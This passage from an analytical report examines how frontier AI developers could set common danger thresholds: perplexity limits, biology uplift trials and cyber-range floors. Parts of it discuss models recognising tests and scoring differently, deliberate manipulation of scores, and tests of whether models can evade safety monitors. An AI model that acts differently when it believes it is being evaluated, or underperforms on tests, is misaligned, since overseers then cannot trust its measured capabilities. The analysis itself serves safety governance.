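Pachocki, as quoted by Stanciuc, proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a better successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Crossing a limit would therefore depend on progress in safety research, whereas the triggers in OpenAI's current framework lead to safeguards against a particular kind of misuse.

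Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as a shared measure and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

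But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary that shares the post's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This seems too harsh, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could hold a company back for a long time. Without a first number or milestone, though, nobody can tell whether the proposal would have stopped any model OpenAI has built.

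### Why the scores are not comparable

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal source code. Anthropic also uses its own data. If one company's code is more repetitive, a model will predict it more easily and get a lower loss without being more capable.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores also depend on the training data and on the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the same word a 25% probability. The first model's tokeniser treats the word as one token, so the loss on that token is 1.39. The second model's tokeniser splits the word into two tokens, and the model gives each a 50% probability, so the average loss per token is 0.69, although both models predicted the word equally well. Averaging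 over characters instead of tokens can correct for this, but not for a difference in the text itself.

A common limit of, say, 0.75 would therefore mean different levels of ability at OpenAI and Anthropic, and outsiders could not tell which company had accepted the stricter limit. This is the second case in the table above, except that nobody knows the size of the bias.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published the company's own loss curve. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and offered to work on shared measures. Because the two companies measure loss on different data, he compared the shapes of their curves but not their heights. He also identified three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

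One drawback of loss is that it does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal reports the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
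| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical to one another, on Anthropic's data | 130, 133 and 140 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the capability index. No loss limit could have usefully separated o3 from GPT-4o either, because their losses were almost the same even though their capability scores were 22 points apart.

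Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound, so a high loss is poor evidence that a model is not capable. This is a serious weakness in a trigger based on loss, because a developer that stays on the permitted side of the limit still can't rule out that its model is dangerous.

The examples are from a period when reinforcement learning brought unusually large gains. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published losses changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A loss limit might therefore capture more of current progress than it would have in 2024 or 2025. But Kaplan's point still holds, because a developer could still make large gains after pretraining.

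Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could change their measured loss through the way they arrange training or format the test. This would remain a problem even if every company used the same text. A company close to the limit might be able to stay on the permitted side without giving up much ability.

The third drawback Kaplan describes is that if developers could not improve pretraining beyond some point, they might build smaller base models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. The limit would then change how companies build powerful models without necessarily slowing those companies down, and the resulting models could be harder to trust.

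Four days before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Kaplan has now proposed that companies track a general capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results for models that the public cannot use.

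These measures would cover the effects of reinforcement learning, but they would bring back the problem of elicitation. A tester who runs capability benchmarks has to find the best prompt and get round refusals, which measuring loss does not require. Companies would also need a common version of the Epoch index, since the scores in Kaplan's comparison come from Anthropic's own version. Otherwise, each company's choice of benchmarks could affect its result.

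Limits based on computing power would be simpler to compare, but they seem worse than either approach. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, far below what outsiders had assumed. Companies are getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models. Perplexity would at least reflect gains in pretraining efficiency.

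### A shared dataset

Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, call Pachocki's idea "good, but less good than other pacing proposals" (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). They analyse a simple version in which companies would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months.

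Pachocki had already acknowledged four difficulties with perplexity: companies' scores are hard to compare, the measure isn't tied to tests that would tell a developer what to do, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think the comparison problem is fairly easy to solve, because a reasonable third party could create a shared dataset and use it to evaluate every leading company's models.

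A shared dataset would remove the differences caused by each company using its own source code. The evaluator would have to keep the text secret, because a company could train on it and get an artificially low loss, making its score useless for comparison. The evaluator would also need access to base models that companies normally keep private. It would have to choose the text carefully, because a company whose training data happened to resemble the test might reach the limit sooner than an equally capable rival.

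Larsen and colleagues worry more about deliberate manipulation. They imagine a capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. By that measure it would look hopeless, although it could write good code with other letters. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but a company might find subtler ones. Auditors might have to read the training algorithms and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

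Even a competent auditor would find some cases unclear. A company might have good technical reasons for changing its tokeniser or training a model to predict several tokens at once, and the change might also raise the model's measured perplexity. The auditor would then have to decide whether the company had manipulated the score or improved its methods.

Another concern is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using in larger models. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an *overhang*. If someone stole the methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could suddenly jump to where they would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict progress in pretraining algorithms too. They still think a temporary delay would probably help, because it would give people more time to prepare, and because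 the limit might last or loosen only gradually.

They also accept part of Kaplan's first objection, that today's base models may already be good enough for further training to produce an AI researcher better than any human. That researcher could then help build still more capable systems despite the limit. They think this makes a perplexity limit incomplete, but harmful only if it displaces better rules. They support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, a condition Pachocki did not specify.

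### Which agreement should come first?

Developers could adopt the simple version of the perplexity limit before their scores are comparable. Each company would promise not to go below its own current loss, and an auditor would compare the company's new models only with its older ones. Mowshowitz thinks companies' numbers need not be comparable at first, because the change within each family of models matters most.

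But such a promise would freeze the companies at different levels of ability, so a company that was behind would have good reason to refuse. If developers want one limit for everyone, they need a common way to measure before they can set it.

They could agree earlier on how to choose it. For instance, they could settle who will run the test, which existing model will serve as the reference point and what safety milestone will allow progress beyond it. They should do so now, as Gekker and colleagues advise, while no company knows how its models would score on a shared dataset.

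Outside testers have already run several companies' models on the same hazard benchmarks, including virology questions and cyber ranges, and the comparisons are imperfect but usable. But the developers have not agreed on what to do at any particular score, so a first common trigger would add more than another round of comparable results. With perplexity, by contrast, an agreed number would mean little until someone had built a common test.

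A perplexity limit also could not replace triggers for particular dangers. Perplexity measures general ability, and OpenAI's version measures it on source code, which is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. A company could also remove dangerous biology papers from a model's training data without much effect on how well the model predicts code.

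A perplexity limit would also restrict developers much more than a biology trigger would. After a model crosses a biology trigger, its developer can filter dangerous biology requests and leave the rest of the model available. A developer that reaches a perplexity limit would have to stop improving its base models for every use, including medicine and cyber defence. Companies would therefore probably want stronger evidence that their rivals were keeping to a perplexity limit.

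## Can a benchmark score serve as the trigger?

A developer can use a benchmark score to decide when to examine a model more closely, but in biology no existing score is good enough to use alone in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Models now beat experts on written tests, but trials of how much they help people with laboratory work have found smaller and less certain effects.

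### What a score has to do

A benchmark score can serve as a trigger only if it still separates stronger models from weaker ones, other people can reproduce it, and it rises when the danger rises. Gekker and colleagues ask for much the same from a capability threshold, and also want it to be clear enough that experts who see the results agree on whether a model has crossed it. They point out that an overly strict test also does harm, because it restricts useful models needlessly and people may no longer trust it when a real danger appears.

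A test can still separate stronger models from weaker ones when its trigger no longer does. The best scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are in the mid-50s, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but OpenAI's trigger is 31%, and at least five open models score far above it. A trigger of 60% would separate future models from these, but someone would have to show that models become dangerous at about that score. That is hard because the test measures what a model knows, while the threshold concerns what a person can do with the model's help.

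### Written tests and laboratory work

Models help novices with written biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

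The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model helps a novice, even when the task is entirely written.

Laboratory work also requires manual skill, and until recently there was little evidence on whether models help with it. METR (2026) reports that o3 outscored 94% of virologists on a written test, but that this result did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. The research group Active Site ran a trial to find out.

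*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a randomized trial held in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

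The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though chance could explain that gap (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant.

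People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the results and estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62.

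Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, possibly because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it.

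The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. The organisers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people finished. Even if models doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. Two more successes in the group with models would have changed the ratio between the groups from 0.79 to 1.18.

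The participants also used models that are now several generations old, and had only four hours of training with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Still, the trial shows that a model can outscore nearly all virologists on a written test without giving novices a large, obvious advantage in the laboratory. A trigger based on the written score alone would not have distinguished between the two.

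### Uplift as the trigger

A developer could instead tie the trigger to uplift itself, which is closer to what the biology thresholds describe. Anthropic has come nearest to doing this. In its trials, people write a plan for a biological task with or without a model, and graders score the plans. Anthropic set the signal in advance at a ratio of 2, meaning that people with the model score twice as high as people without it.

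In the results Anterola and colleagues collected, the ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the signal. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors.

These figures seem to rise steadily toward a limit and then fall slightly, but they come from small samples and have no confidence intervals. Anterola and colleagues point out that both the rise and the fall may be noise.

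An invented example shows how large the noise can be. Suppose ten people with a model average 60 points and ten without it average 30, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. The ratio is 2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.3 to 3.2. Evaluators could not use this trial to distinguish a true ratio of 1.97 from one of 1.5 or 2.5. Whether a threshold of 2 is met would therefore depend heavily on which people signed up.

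Larger trials would help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that researchers first decide on the smallest uplift that would worry them, and then recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. They argue that the usual priorities of behavioural science should be reversed here, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. A developer that wants to claim safety should also have to show that the uplift is below a stated limit, not just that the trial found no significant difference.

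By that standard, Active Site's pooled result counts against a fivefold improvement on a typical laboratory task, Vaccaro and colleagues' example of a worrying effect. It does not rule out a twofold improvement, the size of Anthropic's signal.

The newest results are harder still to turn into a number. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams of specialists work with the model on two scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the findings from the system card:

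| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimated time to reproduce the teams' work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacterial viruses), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

The time estimate nearly doubled between two models released less than two months apart, yet no report was rated as very feasible. Graders also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited studies with only a shallow connection to the problem. This model could therefore set off a trigger based on time saved but not one based on feasibility. The first two rows also rest on estimates by graders and participants, not on measured differences between people with and without the model.

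### Success at one stage and success overall

A model can be excellent at one stage of a long task and hardly change a person's chance of completing it. When the stages must be passed in order, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. The table uses invented probabilities for a task with three stages.

| Case | Planning | Laboratory work | Later work | Overall success |
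|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Model makes planning certain to succeed | 100% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Model doubles success in the laboratory | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.8% |

In the second case, a planning test would show a perfect score, although the chance of finishing has risen by only 0.1 percentage points. In the third case, the score would not change even though the danger has doubled. Anterola and colleagues make this argument about biology, where models help most with information and the remaining obstacles are mainly physical or depend on practical skill.

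The argument is weaker for people who are bad at planning. If someone's chance of planning successfully is 20% without a model and 80% with one, their overall chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. That is still small, but it is four times as high, and expected harm also quadruples if the number of attempts and the harm from each success stay the same. Large gains in planning are of little concern only if planning was never much of an obstacle, or if a later stage is close to impossible.

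Alternative routes weaken the reassurance further. Suppose there are two ways to do the laboratory work, each with an independent 5% chance of success. A person who can try both has a chance of 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or about 9.8%, of succeeding with at least one. The overall chance of success is then about 0.8%, about twice the figure for a single route.

If a model raises the second route's chance of success to 30% and leaves the first unchanged, the chance of getting through the laboratory stage becomes 1 − (0.95 × 0.70), or 33.5%, and overall success rises to about 2.7%. A trial that tested only the first route would find no uplift. Anterola and colleagues think at least two stages of a biological attack may have substitutes of this kind, though they acknowledge that experts disagree.

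The hands-on stages may also become easier. Anterola and colleagues point to AI systems that work with smart glasses and robots to guide people in the laboratory, and to tools that automate experimental design. None of these projects demonstrated a complete attack, but a developer that relies on the need for practical skill as a barrier would have to keep checking that the barrier still exists.

### Why there is no biology floor yet

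Anterola and colleagues tried to set a common minimum trigger for biology and concluded that nobody can do so yet. They looked for a test that models have not mastered, that people beyond a single developer have validated, and that covers the whole task. The table summarizes their assessment of the main candidates.

| Test | Can scores still rise? | Who has used or validated it? | What does it cover? |
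|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | SecureBio, OpenAI, Anthropic | Practical knowledge for one stage |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No | OpenAI, with an outside firm | Planning |
| Troubleshooting test introduced with GPT-5 | Yes | OpenAI, with an outside firm | Practical knowledge for some stages |
| Test of designing biological sequences | Yes | Anthropic, with an outside firm | Design |
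| Anthropic's uplift trials | Not applicable | Anthropic | Most of the task |

The virology test meets the first two conditions but covers only part of the task. The uplift trials cover much more of it, but Anthropic has not standardised them and outsiders cannot repeat them. In cyber security, by contrast, Anterola and colleagues think a cyber range can support a floor, because an outside body can watch a model attempt an attack from beginning to end.

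Better tests would not completely solve the problem, because nobody can check the resulting estimates against past attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts each year is effectively zero, and nobody has observed how often a full attempt succeeds.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a floor could look like once better estimates exist. Experts would give a range for the chance of success at each stage, with and without the model. A computer would then draw thousands of combinations from those ranges and calculate the overall uplift for each. The floor would be triggered if the 90th-percentile uplift exceeded a number fixed in advance. If that number were 2, the model would have to more than double the chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulated cases. The uplift would also have to come mainly from the hands-on stages, so a high virology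 score could not trigger the floor by itself.

This design treats uncertainty as a reason for caution. Active Site's pooled estimate was 1.42, but if its uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the published range implies about a one-in-eight chance that the true figure is above 2, and a 90th percentile of about 2.1. A similar rule would therefore be narrowly triggered by a trial that many people would find reassuring. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate is for a typical task, not a complete attack. A developer under such a rule would have a good reason to pay for a larger trial, since a narrower range could bring the model back under the limit.

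The restriction to hands-on stages seems harder to defend. In the example of the poor planner, help with planning alone quadrupled the chance of success, but the floor would not have counted it. Anterola and colleagues exclude such gains because they expect them to leave the chance of completing an attack unchanged, so a floor that counted them could be triggered when the danger had not grown. Their expectation is roughly right for someone who could already plan well, but not for the poor planner.

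### Models that recognise the test

Any numerical trigger assumes that a model performs about as well in the test as it would for a real user. This assumption is getting weaker. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, 43% of transcripts showed the model internally treating the situation as a test in a way that affected a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. To get these figures, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review each transcript, and a judge score it.

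These were audits of behaviour, so the percentages do not apply to biology tests. They also do not show how much the model's results changed, or in which direction. The main complaint in cheema's article is that Anthropic reported how often the model noticed the tests but hardly anything about the effect on its results.

For a trigger, how much a model's score changes when it recognises a test matters more than how often it recognises one. If a model recognises a biology test and scores lower as a result, the trigger fires too late, just as it does when elicitation is weak. Anterola and colleagues suggest that something like this might explain why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than Opus 4.5. A tester could check for this effect by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and publishing the difference in scores. But if the model recognises both versions as tests, the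 scores will match, and both may be too low.

### Developers that aim for the number

A score can also become less informative once something valuable depends on it. For example, a developer that must add expensive safeguards once its model scores 31% has a reason to keep the score at 30%.

A developer could get a model's score below the trigger without making the model much safer, for example by removing the topics the test covers from the training data while leaving related knowledge in place. It could also use weaker prompts, or count refusals as wrong answers, which was enough to put GPT-5.4 below one of OpenAI's triggers. This can all happen without dishonesty, since a team under pressure to release may stop looking for better prompts once the score is low enough.

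Leaked questions cause the opposite error. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a model that saw a cyber task in training and recalls the solution. Its score suggests an ability to do original research that it may not have. A trigger based on that score would fire too early, which is safer than firing too late but makes the test easier to dismiss.

An outside tester with private questions can prevent much of this, as SecureBio does in part. Even then, a developer could narrow its model's knowledge in ways that lower the score more than the danger. Using several different tests makes this harder, but someone has to decide what to do when the results conflict.

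### Letting judgement decide

For these reasons, many developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes this as current industry best practice, because a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum adds that it is still unclear which combination of evidence would be enough. Anthropic goes further in its policy, asking for "a compelling argument" that a model does not significantly increase the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe.

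Anthropic's recent decisions show that judgement can account for weaknesses that an average score could easily hide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model shares several weaknesses with Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" for the upper biology threshold, because they limit how well a model can replace a rare expert. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly but cannot tell a good idea from a bad one may be of little use to a team that relies on it to do so.

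The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check the verdict. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross the upper threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold either, then cleared Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. In November it cleared Mythos 5.2 as well. Each decision may well have been right, but a reader of the system cards could not have said in advance what result would have changed it.

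Mowshowitz, who agreed with the biology verdict on Mythos 5.2, says of the process, "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks it mostly produces good decisions, but is not convinced it would catch a sudden jump in ability before the model was released. He wants Anthropic to state what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

That request seems reasonable. Anthropic could state before testing that a feasibility score of 6 out of 10, for example, would count as strong evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. It could still conclude that the model had not crossed it, but it would have to explain why in public. OpenAI already does roughly this in biology.

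Relying on judgement has caused fewer problems in practice than it might have, because Anthropic has added protection without waiting for a firm verdict. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although it had decided that none of these models crossed the upper threshold. But that was also Anthropic's own choice, and another developer with the same evidence could have released its model without the expanded safeguards.

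### A trigger for a closer look

A benchmark score that is too weak as evidence to decide whether to release a model may still be good enough to start an investigation. The Frontier Model Forum similarly thinks that crossing the biology threshold itself should mainly inform decisions about further assessment or safeguards, because information alone may not be enough to make a weapon.

This lowers the standard the score has to meet. If a false alarm leads to a few weeks of testing instead of a cancelled release, the trigger can be low enough to catch most dangerous models, even if it also catches many harmless ones. Developers would have less reason to tune their models to lower the score, because a high score would not by itself keep a model off the market. METR's template for smaller developers already uses cheap question sets in this way.

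Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more precise version. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift changes with scores on several benchmarks, and then predict the uplift of a new model from its scores alone:

predicted uplift = β₁ × score on test 1 + β₂ × score on test 2 + …

Each β is the change in predicted uplift when that score rises by one point. A developer would run a new trial with people if the predicted uplift passed a preset limit, and would otherwise do occasional spot checks.

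It is hard to find enough trials to estimate the weights. Active Site's trial is the largest of its kind, but participants could switch freely between models, so it gives only one estimate for a whole generation of them. Anthropic's trials score written plans, so their ratios cannot go directly into the same equation. Until several trials have used the same tasks with models of different strengths, such a prediction would be mostly guesswork.

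*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests a way to build that record. Because long trials don't fit the companies' release schedules, it proposes running them separately, ideally every six months, to check whether benchmarks still predict real uplift. Active Site's timetable supports this approach, since it finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. GovAI considers a shortage of skilled people, especially people to run operations, a bigger obstacle than cost. It also wants new trials that measure how much AI helps experts, which would be considerably harder to design.

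Using a score to trigger closer examination also has weaknesses. Every leading model now passes the old cut-offs on written biology tests, so every release would trigger an investigation and the score would no longer help decide which models need one most. A developer could also investigate, find the results unclear and release the model anyway. To prevent that, the rule would have to state what the investigation must include and which safeguards stay on until it is finished. GovAI advises companies to develop those safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed, because a company that starts building filters only after finding strong uplift may already have released the model.

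## How could a common threshold be derived?

Developers must be able to justify a common threshold to one another. They could derive it from the harm they want to prevent, the first time a model passes a hard test, the skills an attack requires, the policies they already have, or the trend in general ability. These methods have so far produced two fairly exact proposals, for cyberattacks and automated AI research, both by Anterola and colleagues.

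| Method | Starting point | Cut-off proposed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | The most added harm that people will accept | None |
| First success | A test that no earlier model had passed | Any complete run of a cyber range |
| Precursor abilities | The skills that make up a dangerous ability | None |
| Shared minimum | Developers' existing thresholds | AI progress at five times its usual speed for three months |
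| Extrapolation | The trend in a general measure of ability | A limit on pretraining loss, with no figure yet |

### Starting from harm

Expected harm has the clearest rationale, because thresholds are meant to prevent harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended it as the natural unit for misuse thresholds. A year later, Murray and co-authors published a six-step procedure for estimating it, which Anterola and colleagues follow. Analysts describe attack scenarios, model how each would unfold, estimate the risk without AI, choose tests that track the relevant ability, estimate how much risk a model with a given score would add, and combine the results. Someone must also decide how much added harm is intolerable. The threshold is then the score at which a model would add that much harm.

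For each kind of attack, the calculation is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues' figures for phishing that steals people's login details, before any help from AI, are:

80 million attempts × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion a year

They divide all cybercrime into ten categories like this one, estimate the cost of each with and without AI, and add up the differences. In their baseline, cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. They compare this with $1 billion, the level of damage at which California's SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic.

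Suppose people would accept at most $1 billion a year of extra harm from phishing. If the number of attempts and the harm per success stayed the same, the success rate could rise only from 10% to 10.125%, since 80 million attempts × 0.00125 × $10,000 per success is $1 billion. No benchmark could detect such a small change. If the success rate stayed at 10%, a 1.25% increase in attempts would also reach the limit. Models much weaker than Mythos Preview could plausibly cause that increase, so the limit would apply to models that no developer treats as dangerous.

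This happens because SB 53's $1 billion figure applies to a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat the figure only as a rough guide. About 73% of the added harm in their model comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, whereas the companies' cyber thresholds describe attacks on hardened targets.

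The authors acknowledge that most of the other inputs are their own assumptions. The $500 billion total comes from outside research, but its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the figures for the ten categories to add up to that total, and assumed how much AI helps in each category and how far restricted access reduces the harm. The categories also overlap, since a stolen password may be the first step in a ransomware attack. The estimate leaves out any help that AI gives defenders, but $18.25 billion would remain even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from the low-skilled categories.

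The paper makes only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in harm even if the true baseline were $100 billion. That seems likely, since AI would need to increase cybercrime by only 1%. But the estimate covers a single level of ability. To find a threshold, someone would have to repeat it for weaker models and show where the added harm becomes intolerable, and the assumptions are much too rough for that. In biology, where there are no past attacks to learn from, the same method has not produced even a minimum estimate of harm.

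### The first complete run

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber floor on the fact that no model released before 2026 had finished The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both finished in April. They say the floor would stand even if the dollar figures were revised, because it does not depend on them.

Under the proposal, a developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of complete runs is distinguishable from zero. Every model gets 100 million tokens per run and the same test set-up, and the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. The proposal uses this cyber range rather than other cyber tests because models had not mastered it, an outside institute runs it, and it covers a whole attack. It excludes Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because the best models already solve about 93% of it. It also excludes OpenAI's internal version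 of another test, CyberGym, because outsiders cannot check it.

They chose the first success as the cut-off because it is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%. They add that OpenAI and the AI Security Institute independently saw a meaningful threshold at this point. This reason is weaker, since OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex High even though the model never finished the range.

The first complete run is only the lowest of three levels. The middle level covers finding and exploiting real software flaws without human help, and the highest covers breaking into hardened networks from start to finish. For the middle level, the paper suggests the full public version of CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on real flaws. The best models solved about 20% of them. The paper also argues that AI has already reached this level for open-source software, because a system of AI agents called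 TitanCA found 203 confirmed zero-day flaws in such software. But the paper doesn't give a score at which either of the top two levels would take effect.

Zero Energy, the hardened but undefended range that both Astra models mastered, would be a natural test for the top rung. If it counted, models would have gone from the bottom of the ladder to the top in about eight months, so a threshold based on first successes needs a steady supply of tests that no model has passed. Such a threshold also marks when models gain an ability, which may be well before or after the ability becomes dangerous.

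### Does the rule guard against luck?

Anterola and colleagues apply their rule to a confidence bound instead of the raw score, so that one lucky run does not decide whether a model has crossed the floor. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives the range of true completion rates compatible with the results of a small number of runs. A model crosses the floor if the lower end of this range is above zero.

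This does not solve the problem. At the usual 95% confidence level, the lower end is the completion rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well as it did. For one success in ten runs, that gives:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.0025

The lower end of the confidence interval is about 0.25%. Even one success in a thousand runs would put it above zero, because a model with a true success rate of zero would never succeed. It is zero only when there are no successes, so the rule is the same as "at least one complete run", whatever the confidence level.

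One success proves that a model can finish the range. But if the model finishes only rarely, whether the tester sees a success depends largely on chance.

| True completion rate | Chance of crossing the floor in 10 runs | In 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 60% chance of failing ten runs in a row. If two developers each had such a model, there would be a 48% chance that exactly one of them had to strengthen its safeguards.

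More runs also make the rule stricter, as the table shows. In the results that Anterola and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 runs and most other models had ten. A model with a 5% completion rate would have a 54% chance of crossing the floor in 15 runs, compared with 40% in ten. The number of runs therefore has to be the same for every developer as well as fixed in advance, because developers who could choose their own number would have a reason to choose a small one.

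One possible fix is to require the lower end of the range to exceed 5%, which takes at least three successes in ten runs. On the institute's April results, Mythos Preview would have met this requirement with three successes and GPT-5.5 would have fallen short with two, although ten runs are too few to distinguish them. The requirement would also fail to flag a model with a true completion rate of 20% about two-thirds of the time.

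It seems better to reverse the burden of proof, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for trials with people. A model would then count as having crossed the floor unless the developer could show that its completion rate was below, say, 5%. Ten failures in a row would rule out only rates above about 26% (at 95% confidence), so the developer would need 59 in a row. If each run cost about as much as the Astra models' runs on Zero Energy, the total would be roughly $10,000 to $25,000, which a leading developer could easily afford.

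The stricter version would produce more false alarms. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 runs. That is tolerable if crossing the floor leads to closer investigation, but harder to accept if it keeps a model off the market.

The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but attackers can use more than 100 million tokens. Testers would need to raise the budget as computing gets cheaper, and each increase would make the floor stricter.

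### A shared list of precursor abilities

A model usually gains some of the skills for an attack before it can carry out the whole attack. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025), Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes building common thresholds from these *precursory capabilities* to replace the differing capability thresholds in companies' policies.

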